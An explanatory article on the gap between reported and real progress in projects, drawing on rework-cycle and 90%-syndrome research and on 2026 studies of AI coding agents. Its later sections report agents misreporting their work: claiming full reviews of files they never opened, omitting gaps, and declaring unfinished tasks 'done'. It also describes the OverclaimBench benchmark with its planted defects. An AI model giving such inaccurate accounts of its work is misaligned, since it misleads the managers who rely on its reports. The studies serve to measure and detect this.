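# Why apparent progress from AI agents misleads those who manage them

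## What is the difference between reported and real progress?

Reported progress is the share of a project that people count as done, including work with faults nobody has found yet. Real progress is the share that is done and will not need redoing. Reported progress tends to exceed real progress in large development projects, with or without AI, and researchers who simulate such projects have studied the difference since the 1980s. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by editing files, running commands and using other tools, matter to this difference because they produce work quickly and also write the account of it that managers rely on. A manager here is anyone who assigns work to agents and decides from their output what to accept, plan or promise.

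*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent reported that a database migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) was finished when it was not. The agent had to make sure that certain tables always had the same indexes, the lookup structures that keep searches fast, whether the tables were newly created, rebuilt or recovered. It wrote the code and ran two tests that compared the indexes. Both passed, and the agent ended with the words "All tasks complete." But when a table already had a composite key (a key that combines several columns), the code exited before the step that ensures the indexes, so any missing indexes would have stayed missing. Only a later reading of the source code revealed the early exits.

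The files in that hand-over existed and the tests passed, so anyone keeping a list would have ticked the task off. That tick would have counted as progress until somebody reread the code.

Conventional project tracking has no category for such a task. In *The rework cycle*, Cooper (1993), a consultant, drew on more than sixty large development projects to criticize standard planning methods for treating every task as "to be done", "in process" or "done", regardless of how good the work is. The migration counted as "done" under that scheme, even though it would need rework.

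### A project of 100 tasks

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks of equal size. Eighty carry the mark "done", and 20 of those 80 contain faults that will force somebody to do them again. Reported progress is then 80% and real progress is 60%. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the progress gap. With N tasks in all, D of them marked done, and U of those D faulty without anyone knowing it:

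- reported progress = D / N
- real progress = (D − U) / N
- progress gap = U / N

In the literature on projects, U is called undiscovered rework. Rework is work that somebody must redo because it was wrong, incomplete or built on something wrong, and it stays undiscovered for as long as people think it is finished. Cooper, in a companion article, includes errors "of commission or omission" in the definition, so a task can be faulty purely because something is missing, as the migration was.

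A manager who reads that 80% of the tasks are done believes that 20 remain, when 40 do. The 20-point error in reported progress therefore makes the manager underestimate the remaining work by half, and the delivery date depends on that work.

Finding a fault lowers reported progress but doesn't change real progress. If a reviewer discovers five of the 20 faulty tasks and reopens them, reported progress falls from 80% to 75% while real progress stays at 60%. The chart shows a drop, but the manager is better informed. Properly repairing those five tasks then raises real progress to 65%.

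This arithmetic simplifies any actual project. It gives a task that needs one changed line the same weight as a task that needs rebuilding, though one could reasonably weight tasks by hours of repair instead. It also ignores that faults often spread. If ten sound tasks depend on a faulty one, some of the ten may need redoing too, and real progress is lower than a count of the original faults would suggest. A more awkward limitation is that nobody can measure U while the project is running, because a fault is no longer undiscovered once somebody has found it. A manager can estimate real progress at the time, but can calculate it exactly only after the faults have been found.

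### How a "done" task can fail to be done

A task marked complete may fall short because the agent never did the work, did it incorrectly, or produced something that works properly but isn't what anyone wanted.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give the plainest example of work that never happened, in which an agent claims to have read a file it never opened. They call this overclaiming. An overclaim is a statement in an agent's account of its work that is contradicted by its own record of actions, so it can be identified without guessing at the agent's intentions or judging the quality of the rest of the work. Real cases are often more mixed. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent listed seven places in an application where it had added a tooltip, the small explanatory box that appears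 over a button. At one of them, a button on a chart, it had added the line of code that makes the tooltip available and some explanatory text, but not the tooltip itself.

Faulty work can be much harder to see. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a first-hand account of building a social app for live concerts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One feature was supposed to switch each concert from "scheduled" to "live" at its starting time. It shipped on March 21, 2026 and did nothing. The production server lacked the standard time zone files, so a routine that ran every 60 seconds couldn't work out any venue's local time and skipped every concert. The routine logged no errors, so from outside it looked as if there were no concerts to switch.

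When an agent builds something that works but isn't what the user wanted, the request was usually vague. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, reproduces an exchange in which a developer asked whether a web page of memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the reader moves down the page. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, but there wasn't one. The agent had chosen a reasonable meaning of "pagination" but not the one the developer intended, so the navigation still needed work.

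Of these failures, only work that never happened requires a false report: if the task counts as done on the agent's word, a statement or a ticked box somewhere must be untrue. An agent that reviews half the files and delivers its findings without mentioning the other half has stated nothing false, but Smyth and colleagues class that as misleading too. Faulty work and unwanted work can both come with a fully accurate report. For example, "I added the routine, ran two tests and both passed" would have been a true description of the migration.

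An agent can also report faulty work as complete. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place and the whole functional chain was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to hold it. Because a faulty implementation and an inaccurate report can occur together like this, Tang and colleagues treat inaccurate reporting, faulty implementation and misread intent as separate categories, and allow an episode to have more than one label.

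The line between undone work and faulty work is also blurry. Meiklejohn had asked the agent to find map coordinates for every concert venue, and the job looked done. During a later outage, it emerged that 204 of 684 scheduled concerts had no coordinates. This could be described as a job done badly or as a job left about 30% undone, and the gap between reported and real progress is the same either way. The missing coordinates also caused a fault elsewhere in the app, because the routine that switched concerts to "live" skipped any concert without them.

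Managers have to look in different places for work that never happened, faulty work and unwanted work. To catch work that never happened, they can compare the agent's account with the record of what it did. That comparison may not reveal faulty work, so somebody also has to examine or run the product under the conditions that matter. Unwanted work can pass both checks, and it comes to light when the person who asked for it tries to use it.

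### What the manager of an agent gets to see

A developer who writes a migration by hand, or sits next to the person writing it, notices without trying to which files nobody opened and which errors went away for no clear reason. By the time the work is finished, they have a rough idea of where it is weak.

Someone who delegates the same job to an agent gets very little of this. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works "independently in the background", in its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, change it and run tests. GitHub is the largest host of shared software projects, and this arrangement is typical of agents that work while their manager does something else. The agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Others can discuss and review the changes first, and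 GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main version as one purpose of that review. According to GitHub's instructions, when the agent has finished, it adds the person who assigned the task as a reviewer, which triggers a notification. Many managers will first see the work when they get that notification.

The agent submits its changes with a work report, its own account of what it did and what state the work is in. There is usually a fuller record called the transcript, the complete log of the agent's messages, its tool calls (each command it ran or file it opened) and the results that came back. GitHub, for example, emphasizes that people can view its agent's steps in logs. But a transcript can be very long, and a manager who read every one in full would lose much of the time that delegation saved, so people read the work report instead.

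Even a full transcript records what an agent did, not the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Finished-looking output misleads managers in the same way as a confident report. It has the outward marks of completed work, such as a full set of files, passing tests or a ticked checklist, whether or not the work is complete. In one of the sessions collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy of the project, so the agent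 had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request had not changed. Someone watching the push might have caught the mistake, but the tests really had passed, and someone reading the summary had no particular reason to ask where the code had gone.

Many agents delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that they start and direct. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent in Claude Code works in a separate context and returns only a summary, so the main agent doesn't have to read through search results and file contents. But this means that the main agent, like its manager, sees a report instead of the work itself, and the human may be reading a summary of summaries. An agent that resumes a long job in a new session similarly depends on notes from an earlier session.

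Managers can check an agent's work without relying on its word. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software and compare its behaviour with what the tests' writer expected. An AI judge is a language model asked to decide whether another agent's work is complete or correct, and its verdict depends heavily on the information it is given. Smyth and colleagues, for instance, give theirs the agent's final reply, any saved report, and a mechanically compiled list of which files' contents the agent had and had not encountered. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare agents. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, uses real problems from public software projects, and a solution passes if the failing tests now pass and no working ones break. None of these measures real progress directly. A test suite covers only the cases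 that somebody thought to write down, and the two tests in the migration did not include the table with the composite key.

### Stocks and flows

The progress gap changes during a project, and researchers usually study these changes with system dynamics, which models a system as stocks (amounts that accumulate) and flows (rates that change them). Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1950s to help managers understand their companies' operations. In an early application, he studied General Electric's appliance plants in Kentucky, where employment rose and fell on a three-year cycle. He showed by hand calculation that the company's hiring and layoff decisions could cause these swings even without changes in the wider economy.

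The standard illustration is a bathtub. The water in it is a stock, and the tap and the drain are flows:

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × time elapsed

A computer model repeats that step many times for several stocks at once, and the level of one stock can affect the flows into another. *System Dynamics*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also lists time delays among the basic elements and attributes to them much of the oscillating or counterintuitive behaviour of such systems.

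The 100-task project has three stocks: 20 tasks still to do, 60 really done, and 20 that everybody believes are done but that contain faults. A progress chart adds the last two together and shows 80 tasks done. A task enters the faulty stock when someone finishes it with a fault and leaves only when someone finds the fault, so the stock grows as long as people or agents create faults faster than anyone finds them. Cooper's rework cycle, a model of this kind, offers an explanation for the 90% syndrome, in which a project reaches about 90% reported completion on schedule and then stalls.

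## Why do software projects stall when they look almost finished?

Cooper's explanation of the 90% syndrome doesn't need anything to go wrong near the end of a project. The faults arise early, while progress looks good, and people find them late. His rework cycle divides a project's work, which may consist of drawings, lines of code or feet of cable, into four pools:

- work to be done, which holds everything at the start
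- work really done
- undiscovered rework
- known rework, whose faults somebody has found but not yet repaired

Staff draw on the pool of work to be done at a pace that depends on their number and productivity. Work quality is the fraction of executed work that will never need redoing. If quality is 0.7, seven out of every ten drawings the staff finish need no more work. The other three contain faults and join the undiscovered rework. According to Cooper, such faults can stay hidden for months or even years, until someone tests the work or tries to use it in a later stage. The rework discovery time is the average time that faults stay hidden.

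Once somebody finds the fault, the drawing joins the known rework, and redoing it takes more staff time. The rework can also be faulty, so some drawings must be redone more than once. If quality stays at q, each piece of work needs an average of 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q attempts. At a quality of 0.2, that is five attempts, the original and four rounds of rework.

Hidden faults also spread to the work that depends on them. *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)* (Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif, 1992) describes a model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which each unit of production creates more new defects when the project contains more undetected ones. Lin and colleagues set the strength of this effect using an earlier study's "explosion factor" for defects between requirements analysis and coding, which was about 15 for ground software and about 25 for flight software.

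### A small model of a stall

A simpler version of the cycle, which returns known rework to the pool of work to be done, is enough to produce a stall. Let W be the work still to do, D the work really done and U the undiscovered rework. (D was the number of tasks marked done in the 100-task example, but here it leaves out the faulty ones.) The team executes p tasks per month at quality q, and faults stay hidden for an average of T months. Then, per month:

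- W changes by −p + U/T
- D grows by pq
- U changes by p(1 − q) − U/T

U/T is the rate at which faults are discovered. If faults stay hidden for five months on average, about a fifth of them are found each month. The project's scope, N = W + D + U, stays constant. Reported progress is (D + U)/N and real progress is D/N.

Adding the changes in D and U shows that the number of tasks reported as done grows by p − U/T per month. At the start U is zero, so the count grows at the full rate p, as if every task were sound. As hidden faults accumulate, people discover more of them each month, and each discovery removes a task from the count. If p stays constant, U levels off at p(1 − q)T, where people find faults as fast as they make them, and the count then grows at only pq. Reported progress therefore slows even though the team works at the same pace throughout.

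For an example, take a team that can execute ten tasks a month and a project of 100 tasks, so that the plan allows ten months. Work quality is 0.5 and the discovery time is five months. Nobody can finish the last few tasks all at once, so suppose that when fewer than 20 tasks are open, the team executes them at a monthly rate of half the number open. The equations then give:

| Month | Reported progress | Real progress | Progress gap (points) |
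|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 16 |
| 10 | 72% | 50% | 22 |
| 15 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 23 | 95% | 84% | 11 |
| 35 | 98% | 94% | 4 |

In month 15 the manager sees reported progress of 90%, up an average of six points a month. At that rate the project would need less than two more months, but the next five points take eight months and the three after that take another year. With perfect quality, the same team would have passed 98% before the end of month 13.

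Extra staff would do little to shorten this tail, because the team is mostly waiting for faults to appear. Even if the team repaired every fault as soon as someone found it, only U/T faults would surface per month, and only a fraction q of the repairs would be sound. Undiscovered rework would then shrink at a rate of q/T, here a tenth per month, and would take about seven months to halve. Finding faults sooner or repairing them better would speed this up.

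The numbers in this example are invented, and the equations hold quality and discovery time constant, although both change during real projects. How long a real project would stall depends on the actual values of both.

### What Cooper found in real projects

Cooper's firm, the consultancy Pugh-Roberts Associates, had spent several years adapting simulation models of the rework cycle to individual projects. From dozens of these he reports effective values for work quality that run from 0.9 down to below 0.1. He also expresses them as full rounds of rework on top of the original work:

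| Type of development project | Full rounds of rework |
|---|---|
| Commercial software | from very little to 1½ |
| Design of large construction projects | about ½ to 2½ |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 |
| Military aerospace | at least 4, usually more |

Commercial software had the least rework. Even one and a half rounds correspond to a quality of 0.4 by the 1/q rule, far above the bottom of the range. Cooper notes that many of these projects adapted earlier products, whereas the aerospace programs were advanced military developments that involved a lot of research. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 1999) quotes compatible figures from an article by Cooper and Mullen. In large commercial programs, 40% of the code needed rework, while software in large defense programs went through rework three times on average. Cooper's most dramatic figures are therefore a poor guide to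 ordinary software.

Even the commercial figures may be too pessimistic. Cooper acknowledges in an endnote that his sample leans toward troubled projects, because easy, smoothly running ones rarely attract consultants. He expects a fuller sample would extend the range of quality upward for every type of project. He also normalized the data so that a unit of revision represents as much effort as a unit of original work, although later rounds usually take less. A quality of 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a team drew everything five times.

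Cooper estimates that faults typically stay hidden for one quarter to three quarters of the scheduled length of the original design effort, or three to nine months if the design was planned to take a year. He simulated projects with different discovery times and found that faster discovery shortens the schedule most when quality is neither very high nor very low. High-quality work has few faults to find, while very low-quality work goes back to the same people and conditions that produced the faults, so it's better to improve those first.

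Cooper then used the model to chart reported progress against real progress. With perfect monitoring, the points would lie on a diagonal line, with 20% reported when 20% is done. In the simulations, real progress is usually lower than reported progress, and a single reported figure can correspond to a wide range of real ones. Lower quality and longer discovery times widen the gap and keep it wide until later in the project. On the chart for a middling combination of the two, a manager could report 90% when 75% or 80% is really done, and keep reporting 90% for a long time while the real figure catches up.

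These charts come from simulations. Cooper suggests that companies check them by drawing their own for a finished project, plotting the progress reported at each point against the share of the project's total hours worked by then. This share differs slightly from real progress as the equations define it, because it includes hours spent on work that later failed, but companies can calculate it from ordinary accounts.

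One of Cooper's clients ran a 1,000-person development project that looked two thirds to three quarters complete. A year later, it seemed to have made no progress or even to have slipped back. The client called this the "lost year" and asked what had happened, which the charts seemed to explain.

In the chart Cooper used to explain the stall, which assumes middling conditions, reported progress can be 70% when real progress is as low as 30%. A year later, real progress has risen by 25 to 30 points, but reported progress can still be 70% or less because people have spent the year finding and repairing work they had already counted as done. Cooper said the project was really about 60% complete by then, so the "remaining 30%" also felt very slow.

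The client's experience was real, but Cooper read the 30% from a simulated chart and gives no independent measurement of the project's work. The diagnosis is plausible because the same thing happens in the small model above as soon as testing begins. Suppose that in month 10, when the team reports 72% and has actually done 50%, a testing campaign cuts the average discovery time from five months to one. Discoveries jump to about 22 tasks a month, while the team still executes only ten. Reported progress falls to 66% in just over a month, then returns to about 72% three months after the campaign began. The team appears to have made no progress in those three months, but real progress has risen from 50% to about 66%, at the same pace as before.

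Another of Cooper's clients kept announcing release dates that it couldn't meet. Its work quality was somewhat higher, but its discovery times were longer because it encouraged teams to bring components to a high level of "completion" before anyone tested the integrated prototype. The simulated chart for those conditions shows that real progress remains very uncertain until the end, when companies announce launches. The company then began testing much more and much earlier. Cooper writes that testing costs rose but total time and cost fell significantly, and that managers at first found the early flood of discoveries a bit "scary". He gives no figures for the improvement, and he was reporting on his own client.

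No one had to deceive the managers in any of these cases. Cooper calls the person who reports 90% completion too early "earnest" and "responsible", and he distinguishes the cause from any tendency of engineers to embellish. A faulty drawing counts as finished because the person who drew it believes it is.

### When spending stands in for progress

Cooper's model explains why a count of finished work runs too high. But in many software projects, nobody could count finished work reliably for much of the schedule. In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid (1988) simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to two interacting factors: managers underestimated the project, and they measured its progress imprecisely because they couldn't see it well.

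The measurement problem starts with the nature of software, which is intangible for most of its development. In a later paper that uses the same kind of model, Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, reports from his field studies that teams typically measure early progress by how fast they spend resources. He quotes the software writer Baber on the reason. A programmer can't say whether a program is 40% or 50% complete, so the easiest answer is to divide the time spent so far by the time budgeted:

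early reported progress = effort spent / effort budgeted

A number calculated this way contains no information about the software. Abdel-Hamid calls such status reports "an echo of the original plan", since a team that spends on schedule will always seem to be on schedule. Toward the end of the project, accomplishments become more visible and people can judge how productive they have really been, so they switch from measuring progress by what the team has put in to measuring it by what the team has produced.

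DE-A, a NASA project to build software that would control a satellite's orientation, shows how an underestimate makes this worse. NASA first estimated 16,000 program instructions and 1,100 person-days of work over 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 person-days over 380 working days. If the team had measured progress only by the share of the original budget it had used, it would have reported 91% after 1,000 person-days, when it had done 45% of the work the project eventually took. An error this large requires both a bad budget and a poor view of the software, because a sound budget would have kept the measure roughly accurate and a good view of the software would have exposed the bad budget early.

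That calculation is an illustration, because DE-A's managers did notice during the project that the system was growing. But for most of design and coding they kept the original completion date and added people. NASA required the software to be finished and frozen 90 days before the satellite's launch, and the managers hired heavily as that deadline approached. Effort therefore doubled while the schedule overran by only 19%, so someone who watched only the calendar would have missed most of the trouble.

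Managers still treat spending as progress. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes project managers who treat the percentage of resources used as the percentage complete. It attributes the ubiquitous answer of "90%" to not knowing how much is done, combined with some optimism and professional pride. Scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, similarly warns in *Statusing Progress* that an activity can use up 80% of its scheduled time and accomplish only 10% of the work.

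The model behind these studies is best known from *Software Project Dynamics*, a 1991 book by Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick. It has more than 100 causal links in four connected parts. The production part covers design, coding, review and testing, including errors that reviewers miss and that surface only in testing. The control part covers how managers judge progress from the state of the work, and the planning part covers how they use that judgment to estimate the remaining effort and adjust the schedule or the staff. The human resources part covers hiring and training, which temporarily slows down the experienced staff who teach new people. An error in perceived progress can therefore lead to errors in staffing. Managers who think the work is nearly done don't hire in time, and if they find out late that it isn't, they hire people who need training just when the project has the least time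 for it.

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built this structure from interviews with project managers in five organizations and from published research. They meant it for medium-sized projects of 10,000 to 250,000 lines of code in a familiar in-house setting, and left out the definition of requirements. They said they wanted to understand how projects behave over time, not to predict exact numbers of errors.

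NASA wasn't one of the five organizations, so its projects were a reasonable test of the model. In *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models*, a master's thesis that Abdel-Hamid advised, Stephan (1992) compared the model's output with records of DE-A and a sister project, DE-B. The typical error in the estimated completion date was about 1% for DE-A and 2.5% for DE-B. For cost it was 9.3% and 2.8%, and for staffing 17.6% and 11%. Stephan had set 10% as an acceptable error. Both staffing errors exceeded that, but he accepted them because the simulated curves followed the same trend as the real ones.

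The close match on completion dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because managers hardly changed their estimates for long stretches. DE-B's managers didn't change theirs until day 260 of a 335-day project, and a model that also holds the date steady will match them well. More importantly, Stephan tested estimated dates, cost and staffing, but not perceived progress. His results support the model as a description of how NASA managed these projects, but they don't directly show that the managers overrated their progress as the simulation implies.

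### Two chip projects that stalled

Ford and Sterman thought Abdel-Hamid's explanation was too narrow. They argued that it depends on people underestimating the size of a project, yet projects with a clear and stable scope can stall too. In a 2003 journal article, they looked for a cause in the order in which people do the work.

Their evidence comes from the semiconductor industry. A project they call Rattlesnake was meant to develop a specialized chip in 34 weeks. The plan went from product definition through design, layout and prototype testing to production, without repeating any stage. By week 34 the project had apparently completed 79% of its scope. But tests of the prototype revealed major problems that sent the team back to the design, and tests of the second prototype revealed more. Rattlesnake finished in week 81, so the last 21% took 47 weeks.

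Python, a medium-sized chip project, stayed close to its schedule until week 20. At its deadline in week 39 it was 73% complete. According to Ford and Sterman, progress then slowed from 1.8% to 0.9% a week, and the project finished in week 69, or 77% late. Neither project had reached 90% at its deadline, so the name "90% syndrome" describes only the general pattern. A manager at another company told Ford and colleagues that products there took, on average, two and a quarter times as long as planned. He offered predictions only "plus or minus a project" because the times varied so widely.

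Ford and Sterman drew the two progress curves from records such as how long each project phase took and, for Python, how many lines each version of the design code had. The schedules and the slowdown are therefore well documented. But the curves don't necessarily show what managers believed in any given week, and they don't distinguish sound work from work with hidden faults.

Python's organisation practised concurrent development, in which phases overlap to save time. For example, designers start before the product definition is complete, and people in later phases start before the design is complete, so many of them work from preliminary information. If the specification changes or turns out to contain an error, everything built on it may also need changing, and people in later phases are often the ones who discover the problem.

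Correcting a fault can take a long time after it is found. Suppose that testers find a short circuit between two layers of a prototype chip and trace it to the design. They explain the problem to the designers, who revise and recheck the design. Other staff then redo the layout and the masks, fabricate a new prototype and test it. Each step takes a minimum amount of time, and additional engineers can't produce a prototype before its design is ready. The correction may also contain another fault, which nobody can find until the new prototype reaches the testers.

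Ford and Sterman conclude that overlapping phases can cause the 90% syndrome even when resources are ample. They modeled a project with no limits on staff or equipment, so that only minimum durations and dependencies between phases limit its progress. To estimate the dependencies, they asked people on the Python project how much work one phase could do once an earlier phase had released a given share of its own. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specifications, thought design could start with very few of them, while the designer and the design manager thought design needed most of them first.

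With these estimates and others from their fieldwork and earlier research, the model closely reproduced Python's progress, including the stall. This shows that overlap and delayed discovery are sufficient to produce such a curve. It doesn't show that they were the only causes in Python, because Ford and Sterman set the model up for that project, and a different set of causes might produce a similar curve. The simulation assumed "ample resources", but Python had some staffing problems, which they hold largely responsible for the remaining differences between the model and the records.

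The plan also contributed to the stall. Python's managers assumed a single release of the design, no repeated work between phases and higher productivity than the team could achieve. People on the project repeatedly described this optimism to Ford and Sterman, and experienced managers said they expected to repeat work but often had to plan with "stretch objectives". The plan's underestimate was similar to Abdel-Hamid's, even though growing scope wasn't Python's problem. The stall would have been smaller if the schedule had included two rounds of prototype corrections.

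In the simulations, overlapping phases made projects finish sooner. Compared with Python's actual degree of overlap, 50% more overlap shortened the project by 22%, and another 50% saved only 6% more. Total work also fell, from 1.55 to 1.27 times the project's scope. Ford and Sterman attribute this to longer correction loops, since people discover problems further from where they arose. But the share of tasks that reached the customer with uncorrected errors rose from 5% to 6.7%.

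That last result depends partly on an assumption. Ford and Sterman had heard from engineers that checking suffers when phases overlap and deadlines are tight, so they made the model less likely to detect a fault as overlap increases. Given that assumption, more overlap almost automatically leaves more faults in the work. Their interviews support the assumption, but nobody measured how strong the effect is, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

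Moore and Novak of the Software Engineering Institute have proposed another way that people inherit hidden faults in software. *Modeling the Evolution of a Science Project in Software-Reliant System Acquisition Programs* draws on the institute's experience with more than 100 assessments of government software programs. In their account, a small team quickly builds a prototype with attractive features but little attention to robustness or documentation. Users like it, and starting again seems too slow, so the prototype becomes the basis of the production system. The production team inherits faults in the prototype's architecture and finds them one at a time, and each repair disturbs other parts. Moore and Novak believe that this can cause the 90% syndrome, and their preliminary simulations support the idea. They present it as a hypothesis, and the numbers in the simulations don't come from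 any single program's records.

Better planning alone may not keep a project built on an inherited prototype from stalling. The manager knows the prototype will need some repairs, but the ones that take the most work involve design flaws nobody suspects yet, so they are especially hard to estimate.

Python's simulated stall appears even when nobody hides faults. Before the first prototype exists, a designer can truthfully report that the design is finished, and neither the designer nor the manager can know about the short circuit. People do sometimes hide faults they know about, and Ford and Sterman show in a companion article that this makes the syndrome worse.

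## How often do agents report unfinished work as finished?

The chip designers in the Python project believed their design was finished when they said so. An agent that overclaims makes a cruder error, because its own transcript contradicts its report. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how often this happens. Their figures range from about one report in seven to four in five, largely because the groups counted different things.

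### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark called OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, that gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief on them. It has five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
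- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan based on a software team's backlog (519 documents)

The tasks are long but feasible. The researchers didn't break any tools, withhold any files or put the agents under pressure. The largest folder takes up 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight commercial models they tested. The instructions also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, so a report that doesn't mention gaps in the review omits information the agent was asked to provide.

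Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. This left 1,140 runs. The commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Claude Code.

To find out what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. If at least one of those lines turned up in the result of a tool call, by the agent or by one of its subagents, the file counted as read. Seeing the file's name didn't count. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into three classes:

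- explicit overclaim, if the report claimed a complete review
- omission, if it made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap
- admission, if it disclosed the gap

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In their reports on those runs, they overclaimed in 409, omitted the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading", so 80.4% of the 774 reports were misleading.

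The most extreme overclaim came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened one of the 240 proofs and reported having read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra misled more subtly, by omission. It correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported partial work properly in one of its proof reviews. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number it had read in each folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

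| Model | Read something from every file | Misleading, among incomplete reviews | Misleading, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
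| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| All models | 32% | 80% | 55% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the most useful for a manager, who doesn't know in advance whether a review was complete. Slightly more than half of all reports on these tasks were misleading. The type of misleading report varied by model. Fable 5 overclaimed in 39 runs and left a gap unmentioned in one, while Grok-4.6 overclaimed in eight and left gaps unmentioned in 54.

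These percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large folders and evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Each model repeated the tasks many times, but there were only five of them.

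A file counts as read if the agent read even one line of it. Only 19.3% of runs covered every distinctive line in the folder, so a stricter definition would have found far more incomplete reviews. Skipping a file isn't always a fault, though. A person planning two weeks of work from 519 documents might sensibly search them instead of reading each one, and say so. The explicit overclaims, which occurred in 36% of all runs, are the firmest result because they are false regardless of how thorough a review should be.

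The AI judge could have misclassified some reports. Smyth and colleagues had it judge all 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report overclaimed or only failed to mention the unfinished work, and both count as misleading. Repetition can't reveal errors the judge makes consistently, but it shows that chance had little effect on the 80.4% figure.

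### Did the skipped files matter?

An unread file does no harm if it contains nothing important. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four serious defects in each folder, such as an alarm for a fraud-detection system whose response action was switched off. They then checked how many of the defects each report mentioned:

| Type of report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
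| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. In one release check, Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules and that this was "not a sample". It had not opened 46 of them, and one of those 46 contained the only planted defect it missed.

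Whether agents reported a defect depended mostly on what they had read. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Falsely claiming to have finished doesn't itself cause the misses, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most. This is partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, whose defects were harder to detect. But someone who reads an admission at least knows that the review is incomplete and can ask for the rest.

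Even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects. In 17.8% of their runs, they had seen less than half of the distinctive lines. Some failures happened even when the agent had seen the whole defect. A model given a single faulty proof to check sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and then certified the proof.

### Requiring agents to delegate

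In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting a large folder among subagents prevents skipped files. They gave the same five tasks to three Claude and three GPT models, and told them either to delegate substantial parts of the review or to do everything themselves. Each version had 600 runs.

Delegation raised the number of reviews that covered every file from 258 to 405, and the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that still had gaps, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This increase was statistically significant among the Claude models, while the GPT models were already close to 100% and stayed there.

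The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews had gaps. A manager who required delegation would therefore be misled less often, but could expect almost no warning when a review was incomplete. The comparison between incomplete reviews is also slightly unfair to delegation, since the reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have been harder cases.

Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation of Opus 5, where the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

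### False claims in real coding sessions

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of agents' reports from everyday development work. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions by developers who agreed to have their conversations with coding agents logged in public projects. They took at most one report from each session and had 435 after excluding sessions where the report was missing or out of scope. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result.

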